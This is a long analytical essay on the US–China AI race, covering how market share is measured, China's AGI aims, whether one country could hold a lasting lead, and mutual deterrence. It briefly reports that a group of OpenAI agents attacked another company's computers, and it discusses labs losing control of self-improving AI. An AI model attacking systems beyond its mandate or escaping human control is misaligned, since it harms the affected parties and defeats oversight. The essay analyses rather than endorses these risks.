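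Krishnan's approach relies on the second possibility, since he wants American companies to sell chips to China. He argues that the sales take revenue from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and so slow their progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued earlier at the same conference that the sales defeat their own purpose, because Chinese companies can use the chips to improve models that compete with American ones. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has shown which is larger. Beijing had just told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and Axios thought this might mean Beijing found Krishnan's argument convincing.

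A large market share is also useful only if it gives the supplier some hold over its customers. If a company can replace one model with another in an afternoon, a high share gives Washington little influence, though chips and data centres are harder to replace. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objects instead that the United States and its allies will never simply switch to Chinese suppliers, because language and culture matter more in AI than in steel or solar panels. If so, neither country can win most of the other's customers, and the contest is over the rest of the world. In October 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs similarly forecast two self-sustaining AI ecosystems, one led by the United States and its main trading partners and the other by China, according to a post on Wu Xiaobo's Caixin blog, *10张图，看懂中美AI较量* ("Understanding the US–China AI contest in ten charts").

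The United States could have the best AI models and still be slower than China to use them in war, although those who hope for military superiority assume that better AI leads to better armed forces. Kahl and Mitre point out that American security agencies do not get early access to the newest models, buy slowly and resist changing how they work, while the Chinese state can require companies to help its armed forces. Hegseth's 30-day rule is an attempt to fix the American delays, but it also leaves less time to test each model. Even a much better conventional force would not let either country ignore the other's nuclear weapons.

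A country that wants the widest use of AI in its economy is mainly assuming that adoption makes the economy more productive. China runs about 2 million industrial robots and installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. But a robot that repeats one movement needs very little AI, and officials with a 90% target have an incentive to overstate adoption. A factory could install a camera that checks for defects and report that it had adopted AI. Widespread adoption is the only type of victory in which a rival's success does no direct harm, since Chinese factories do not become less productive when American ones improve.

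Kahl and Mitre are persuasive that a lead in models is not enough. None of the five races they list has an end point, however, and the list makes it harder to say who is winning, because they do not explain how to weigh one race against another and a gain in one can be a loss in another. For example, moving faster helps with innovation but makes the race to the bottom worse.

### Counting the same market three ways

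Krishnan has suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) that each country's models process. Axios notes that this would be difficult in practice, particularly for Chinese technology. Even with perfect data, the winner would depend on what people chose to count.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one year in a small market where American models cost ten times as much per token as Chinese ones, and where Chinese companies give away more models for people to run on their own computers.

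| Invented figures | American | Chinese | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed for paying customers | 60 trillion | 90 trillion | 40% |
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $0.50 | n/a |
| Revenue | $300 million | $45 million | 87% |
| Downloads of free models | 20 million | 80 million | 20% |

The United States is winning by revenue, where it has passed Sacks's 80% mark, but losing by downloads, where China has 80%. China is ahead by tokens, though neither country has won on that measure. Each measure also misses something. A downloaded model may process billions of tokens in a company's own data centre or never run, and its developer earns nothing from the download in either case. If the downloaded Chinese models run on Nvidia chips, an American company has supplied part of the stack. Sacks has argued that this is better for the United States than encouraging China to build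 its own chips.

Real figures show the same pattern. Al Jazeera's *China vs US* (2026) reports that in September the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent held the top three places by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, partly because Chinese models are cheaper. OpenRouter's rankings cover only part of the market, since they exclude what people type into ChatGPT or a company's own apps. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had just under 16%.

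The size of the American lead in hardware also depends on the measure. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025 and China had 449, a ratio of twelve to one. Measured by electrical capacity, the American lead was less than two to one, at 52 gigawatts to 28, according to the Caixin post. Al Jazeera reports that the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI chip computing power and China just over 14%, a ratio of about five to one. This last measure is the most relevant to training frontier models, but a politician could cite either of the others to alarm or reassure voters.

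Comparisons of the models themselves vary too. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May that DeepSeek's latest model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some analysts put the gap at four months. The 3% and eight-month estimates can both be accurate, because when models improve quickly and tests become easy for all of them, a model that is months behind can still score nearly as well.

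### Is China racing to AGI?

The American case for being first to AGI depends on China also wanting to be first. Transformer argues that Washington has largely imagined this ambition. AI Plus, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies a country can benefit from without being first. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than the English term.

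The Chinese government's actions matter more than its vocabulary. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. They think an AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

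There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan now mentions it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Chinese state media also track who is ahead. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the news agency Xinhua celebrated it as having put China in the lead.

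China's low spending is hard to interpret because American export controls limit how many advanced chips its companies can buy. A company that badly wanted AGI might still spend less and look for cheaper methods. The small gap between Chinese and American models is just as ambiguous. It shows that Chinese companies are working hard on frontier AI, but they would also need good models if they only wanted to sell useful software.

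On the public evidence, China is in a technology race with the United States over chips and models, because it has sped up its work on both in response to American actions. There is little sign of a government crash programme for AGI. American analysts should be cautious about concluding that none exists, because a secret Chinese programme would be easier to hide than a missile site, although it would need a great many chips. They should be equally careful not to repeat the mistake behind the missile gap by assuming, where they lack evidence, that China is building what they would build themselves.

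### Who promoted the race

American alarm about an AI race with China began with the 2017 plan. Transformer traces how companies then used that alarm. In 2018, when senators were considering new rules, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told them that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. According to a New Yorker report, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more, and both won large contracts.

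Under President Biden, the concern shifted from falling behind in an industry to losing a contest that might happen only once. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that the country was not ready. In October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Trump's advisers still saw AI as a race, but they defined winning as selling American technology everywhere rather than reaching AGI first.

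Opponents of regulation have found the race a useful argument. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later raised over $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry.

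Transformer also discloses a connection through its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a commercial motive. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it, though the first observer it quoted was from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm. The measures the two governments have taken against each other, at some loss to themselves, are better evidence of the rivalry. The United States has given up chip sales to China, and in October 2025 China announced that its export rules would cover foreign products containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, metals that many electronic parts need.

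The rivalry is therefore real, but exaggerating it can make it worse. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on Nvidia chips made less powerful to comply with the export rules. American officials took R1's success as proof that the rules had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media took it as proof that the rules had failed and China should rely on itself. Each government then had a reason to do more, and the other took whatever it did as evidence of a race.

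By September 2026, some of the companies that had promoted the race wanted to slow down. Amodei called for slower development after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. Altman agreed and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump replied that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

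This counts against the view that the race is mainly a sales pitch, because the president kept repeating the pitch after two of its best-known promoters had asked for restraint. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) suggests that the race appeals to Trump because America is currently winning it, with new data centres, new power plants and a booming stock market to show for it. An agreed finish line would add little to what he already has, and a rule about when to stop would take some of it away.

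## Could one country hold a lasting lead in AI?

Some supporters of the AI race think the first country to build powerful enough AI could stay ahead permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis and traces the idea's current popularity mainly to two essays from 2024.

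Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *Situational Awareness*. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described "robust military superiority" and outlined a way to achieve it.

Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use the AI to strengthen its armed forces and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the offer too. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

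The argument for a lasting lead needs four premises:

1. One country has a lead.
2. AI that does AI research widens the lead.
3. The country can turn better AI into military or economic power.
4. It uses that power to stop its rivals from catching up.

If any of these is false, the country may still lead for a few years, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, but its rivals will eventually catch up.

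### How far ahead the United States is

American models are probably four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Estimates from mid-2026 ranged from four to eight months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a bigger lead, both put the gap at several months or more.

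A comparison limited to cybersecurity gives a similar result. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

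These estimates cover models that outsiders can test. In October OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not released, and Chinese companies have also begun to withhold their best models. So the real gap could be larger or smaller than the estimated one.

The American lead in chips is much larger. The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

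Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines help preserve this lead, but Chinese companies can get around them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies can also use banned chips without importing them, because the rules cover chip sales but not remote access. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way, in data centres in Southeast Asia.

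Anthropic wants the US government to close these gaps. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since the controls also hold back its competitors, but several Chinese executives have also named the shortage of chips as the main limit on their models.

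Seven times the computing power gives a lead of less than a year, which may seem odd. If every leading company quadruples the computing power it uses for training each year, multiplying computing power by seven takes about 17 months. A country with a seventh of the chips would therefore reach any given level about 17 months after the leader. At eleven to one, the ratio projected in a study cited by Anthropic if Washington tightens the controls, the delay would be about 21 months.

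The actual delay is shorter, so Chinese companies must be making up some of the difference in other ways, such as more efficient methods and copying. The calculation shows that a constant advantage in chips gives a constant lead in time. To lengthen its lead, a country has to keep increasing its advantage in chips, or get more out of each chip than its rival can.

### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of the research, could provide that extra advantage. Anthropic expects this to favour whoever has the most chips. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Once AI systems do the research, it can also run more AI researchers.

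The best public data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the estimated share of researchers' tasks that the agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

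Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents are also much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce important insights for the model's successor.

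OpenAI's figures measure how much AI helps with research, not how much faster AI is progressing. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure progress itself at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though the study wasn't a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

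AI could speed up its own development without causing runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple model, which is not Naam's own, illustrates the difference. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large. The total would never exceed 1.25 times the first improvement. If each improvement led to another of the same size, progress would continue without outside help, and if each led to a larger one, progress would accelerate. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the data are poor.

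AI is speeding up AI research, perhaps about doubling its pace at one leading company, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. Even if it can, a lasting lead depends on whether the follower gets the same speed-up.

In this hypothetical example, a leader is six months ahead of a follower. When the leader's AI becomes good enough at research, it crosses a threshold and the leader's progress becomes four times as fast. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, starting from the threshold. In one version, the follower also speeds up fourfold when it reaches the threshold. In the other, it has fewer chips and speeds up only twofold.

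| Months since leader reached threshold | Leader's progress | Follower's progress (fourfold) | Follower's delay (fourfold) | Follower's progress (twofold) | Follower's delay (twofold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 months | −6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 6 months | 12 | 9 months |
| 18 | 72 | 48 | 6 months | 24 | 12 months |

When the follower reaches the threshold, the leader is ahead by 24 months of progress at the old pace, four times its original lead. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it will take six months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead in calendar time has not changed. Self-improvement looks decisive because the gap in progress has grown. With METR's factor of 1.9 instead of four, that gap would be only about 11 months at the old pace.

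The lead in calendar time grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader, and even then it grows slowly. In the twofold case, the follower is a year behind after 18 months and two years behind after another two years. A government that wanted to use its lead would therefore have to act in the few months when the gap in capability was very large, or find a way to hold the follower back.

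### How ideas reach rivals

Rivals usually catch up faster than such sums suggest, because they don't have to rediscover everything. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that racing ahead can even bring a competitor closer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected this would help, but nobody knew whether it would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach and was almost as good.

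The Soviet Union learned something similar from Hiroshima, but needed four years to test its own bomb. AI companies can move faster because they don't need to mine uranium or build a new kind of factory for each idea. Four months understates the delay, though, since OpenAI must have been working on o1 for some time before releasing it.

A company can also copy a rival more directly through distillation, in which it sends a large number of questions to the rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it some of what the rival spent heavily to learn. Anthropic says it has traced more than 16 million exchanges of this kind, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

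A lot of copying is legal, and it goes in both directions. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on a model released by the American company Meta, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, and give lithography and stealth aircraft as examples. Both depend on huge investment, specialised industry and skills that engineers learn only by doing the work. They argue that AI research spreads through publications, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

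This distinction supports Arbel and Tokson's argument less than it first appears to. Knowledge about AI spreads easily, but AI models run on chips, and the best chips are made with ASML's machines, so the contest over AI is partly a contest over one of their own exceptions. They accept this up to a point, and suggest that a government that wants to stay ahead should look to chips, data centres and electricity.

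### Can chips and secrecy keep rivals behind?

Anthropic makes two replies to the argument from copying. First, it argues that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computing power but cannot replace it. DeepSeek could adopt the idea behind o1, but once both sides have an idea, the side with more chips gets more out of it. Second, distillation also needs chips, because the copier still has to train a model on the original model's answers. Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow to 12–24 months by 2028 if Washington stopped the smuggling, the remote access and the fraudulent accounts.

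That is plausible, and it agrees with the rough calculation from chips. But the lead would be one or two years, and keeping it would require constant enforcement and a China that couldn't mass-produce advanced chips on its own machines. China already has a prototype EUV machine and wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Forecasts based on ASML's history put large-scale production between 2037 and 2044. China also has cheap and plentiful electricity, which would help it considerably once it had the chips.

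American companies could also delay releasing new models, so that rivals find out later what is possible. The essay *America First* points out that a company can delay a release without slowing its own research by as much. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying public American models, the delay would hurt China more than the United States. The essay calls this speculation. Nobody seems to know how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models, and the essay proposes measuring it.

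Keeping the best models secret would be expensive, because AI companies pay for their chips partly by selling access to their models. The White House also wants most of the world to use American AI, which can't happen if the best models stay in the laboratory. Secret models can also be stolen. Arbel and Tokson think models in the networked data centres of private companies are easier targets than nuclear secrets in government buildings, and mention at least one known breach of a major AI company. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Chinese spies steal the leading American model just when the gap between the countries is about to matter.

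### From better AI to power

Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition, whose technology was perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed a very large army with few losses of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create a comparable gap within a few years by compressing decades of research into a short time.

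To gain twenty years of military progress during a six-month lead, a country would have to develop weapons forty times as fast as before, and it would also have to build them. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a country with a better model would still have to obtain minerals, run factories and train soldiers before it could field drones, and that China is strong in manufacturing.

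Software is the most likely exception, because a new ability to hack can be used almost immediately. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. One partner, Mozilla, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month than it had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

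But by November, Epoch AI had found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. Still, within seven months, much of the dangerous capability was available to anyone who could download a model. The American lead was useful mainly because defenders used the time to repair their software.

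Even a very large advantage in conventional weapons or hacking would leave China with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI could overcome them, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to hack. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, and imagines sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and defences that shoot down any missiles that are left. Fetter and Sankaran's warning about constant tracking of submarines and mobile missiles gives his view some support, though Sanchez found little sign that submarines would soon become easy to detect.

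An attacker has to find nearly all of its rival's missile launchers. Suppose a country has 100 separately hidden launchers, and an attacker wants a 90% chance of destroying all of them. If the chances are independent, the attack must succeed against each launcher about 99.9% of the time. A single method that disabled every launcher at once, perhaps through the command system, would remove the need to succeed against each one separately. But the attacker could not fully test such a method without starting the war, and a rival that suspected one could disperse its missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning.

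Nobody can rule out a superintelligence that solves these problems. But there is very little evidence for the more modest claim that an AI lead of a year or two would let the United States disarm China with confidence. Mateusz adds that overwhelming strength often fails to give a country what it wants, even against much weaker opponents, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

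Economic power would take longer to build. If American output grew by 10% a year for two years while China's grew by 4%, the American economy would gain only about 12% relative to the Chinese one. Arbel and Tokson also see little to keep customers with the leader while model rankings change almost monthly. Amodei's entente depends on other countries wanting the benefits of AI enough to choose a side. That is a reasonable hope while the American offer is clearly the best, but less so if China offers something nearly as good at a much lower price.

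### What would the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders see that it is possible, declare an emergency and start to catch up. Gwern asks supporters of the race to state plainly what they would do with that lead, and why they think a government would really do it.

Gwern lists several things the United States could do if it built AGI first. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China, or share the technology with China to buy it off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern doesn't consider asking the AGIs for a better idea a plan if people have already refused to carry out every workable idea the AGIs could suggest.

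Gwern compares this to the mathematician John von Neumann's advice to bomb Moscow at once. Such an attack might in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to carry it out. Mateusz makes the same point about later governments, which did not try to preserve an advantage by attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s.

An attack on China's AI projects would have to hit many more targets than an attack on North Korea's nuclear programme would have. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies but dozens of capable Chinese ones, with a different one taking the lead each time. An attack would also risk nuclear retaliation, and China could try to sabotage American projects in return.

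Amodei's answer to Gwern is that the entente would end in a bargain, in which adversaries would stop competing because they could not win and would get the benefits of AI in return. As Mateusz notes, this works only if they cannot catch up without the chips they have lost. A Chinese government that expected to catch up in a year would have little reason to accept permanent second place. China would also have to trust the stronger side to keep its word, and a lack of such trust helped defeat the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb.

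Anthropic's paper gives a less ambitious answer and says that the competition has no finish line. A lead of 12 to 24 months would let democracies write the first rules for advanced AI, repair their software before others could attack it, and negotiate with China from a stronger position. It would also give companies more time to test their models, since closely matched laboratories are under pressure to cut corners. These are sensible uses for a temporary lead, and none requires attacking anyone. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 the lead is still growing, and the paper does not explain what the United States should do if the lead starts to shrink.

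A third reply is that the United States needs to win so that China doesn't. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and that AI could remove this limit. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei fears that a Chinese lead would let projects tied to the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. But if leads in AI are short and hard to use, a Chinese lead would be too. Even a short lead is more dangerous if the government that holds it is willing to attack, so this reply is a good argument for not falling far behind, though a poor one for trying to get so far ahead that China can never recover.

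Trying to hold a lasting lead could provoke a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or attack American interests before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes most of the chips that the American lead depends on. Huntington wrote that one of the danger points in an arms race comes when one side sees its position weakening but still has time to fight.

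By late 2026, some of the people building frontier AI wanted to use the lead to slow down and make AI safer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. Amodei argued in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that light regulation would use up very little of that lead. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and puts the cost of the main safety proposals at 1 or 2%.

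In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while keeping the export controls. A government that adopted those limits would give up the quickest way to make its lead decisive. His reason is that companies might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage the entente was supposed to secure.

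### Recognition, duration and means

A government could recognise a lead in AI but would struggle to tell whether it was decisive. Tests can show that American models are several months ahead of publicly available Chinese models, but not whether a secret Chinese model is closer or whether an American system could disarm a nuclear power. A president might wrongly believe that the country had a decisive advantage and find out only by trying to use it.

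The lead in chips could last a decade or more if the cautious forecasts about Chinese chipmaking machines are right and export controls hold. This is the best reason to take a lasting lead seriously. The lead in models is much shorter, and rivals have repeatedly closed gaps of this size. A lead that consists mostly of chips will also shrink as China learns to make them, so it could last a long time but probably not permanently.

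The third question of the coherence test is which means are acceptable. Supporters of the race already accept export controls, which three American administrations have used, but they have not said that they would accept an attack on China. Arbel and Tokson argue that a military lead would be permanent only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed its ability to do AI research and kept watching it, or threatened it with annihilation. They write that if this is what winning means, the public ought to be debating it.

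The argument therefore depends most on the fourth premise, that the leader stops its rivals from catching up. A country could have a clear lead, AI that speeds up its own research and much stronger armed forces, and China could still reach the same point a year later. Explosive self-improvement would make it easier to stop China, but a government would still have to decide quickly to do so. So far the United States has relied mainly on export controls, and after four years Chinese models are still less than a year behind.

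## Could AI rivals settle at parity?

If neither the United States nor China can stop the other from catching up, they may end up with AI of roughly equal strength. People who expect this describe two different arrangements. In the first, the countries keep competing, but leads are brief and neither country dominates the other. This requires only that leads stay small. In the second, mutual deterrence, each country threatens to stop its rival from pulling far ahead. Supporters of deterrence fear that a small lead could suddenly become a huge one.

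### A contest without a winner

Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who counted five AI races, expects the competition to continue and predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). The United States would lead in the most advanced models and the services built on them, while China would lead in spreading slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and in putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl thought President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let China buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, made this split more likely.

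The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), says second place might be good enough for most purposes. He compares the leading AI companies to makers of a car whose top speed keeps rising, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about this, but most people have no use for more than 100. Customers can also switch easily between ChatGPT and Claude, whereas people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it.

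Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". The exception is large because governments worry most about these uses. An open-weight Chinese model took only seven months to match much of what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do to Firefox. A seven-month gap matters little to a company that uses AI to write letters, but it can matter a great deal to a hospital that has not patched its software.

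Furman expects the two countries to race constantly, which by definition is not an end state. But companies can keep competing after their governments stop accelerating in response to each other. American and Japanese carmakers still compete, though neither government runs an urgent programme to build a faster car. AI could reach this kind of parity in most of the economy while intelligence agencies kept racing for the best models.

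### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers historical evidence that being first matters less than people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he used three industrial revolutions to test the common theory that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. He found that the countries that did best were those that most widely spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve for decades and are used across the whole economy.

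In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new industry of synthetic dyes and led in much of the science behind it. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which American factories in many industries used to make interchangeable parts, and to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers that American colleges trained. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it did not. Ding's explanation is that American businesses used computers more widely and American universities trained more software engineers.

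This supports Kahl and Furman's view that the first country to build a better model won't necessarily gain much. It does not show that rivals will stay level, since the United States overtook Britain without being first to many of the inventions involved. There are also only three cases, and none of these technologies could do the research needed to improve itself.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, agrees with Ding that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power. AGI might be able to do a job but cost more than other ways of doing it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that countries should subtract the harm done by accidents, misuse and disruption from their gains. By that measure, a country that adopts AI quickly but carelessly could fall behind a slower rival.

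### How mutual deterrence would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, say they think a lead in AI could become overwhelming. They describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

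They argue that if only one country had superintelligence, it might quickly invent weapons its rivals could not defend against. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Other governments therefore have reason to fear a superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails, and cannot rely on a promise that the winner will behave well.

A rival would try to disable the project rather than wait, starting with spying and covert sabotage. It would consider attacking data centres only if these failed. A government that expected to lose its project before finishing it would have little reason to begin, so both countries would hold back. They would not need a treaty, as long as each knew that the other was able and willing to act.

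The main trigger would be what the three authors call an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no people involved in the research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, the systems would do a decade's work in a year. The authors think people would probably lose control of the process if they ran it at full speed with existing safeguards.

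The standoff might hold because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this vulnerability, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Governments would agree not to fortify their projects, tell each other in advance how they would respond to dangerous steps, and build data centres far from cities. They would also let rivals check that a data centre was running ordinary services.

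Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), says that MAIM should delay superintelligence for some years, until countries can move to a system that is easier to verify. So even if MAIM works as intended, somebody still has to design the end state that follows it.

### Would the threat work?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear attack, which is an unmistakable reason to retaliate. A country could add chips and automate its research gradually, without any single step seeming worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute whose founder has called for a moratorium on frontier AI, points out that deterrence requires a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a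 recursion, in which AI improves itself, might take only days or weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold.

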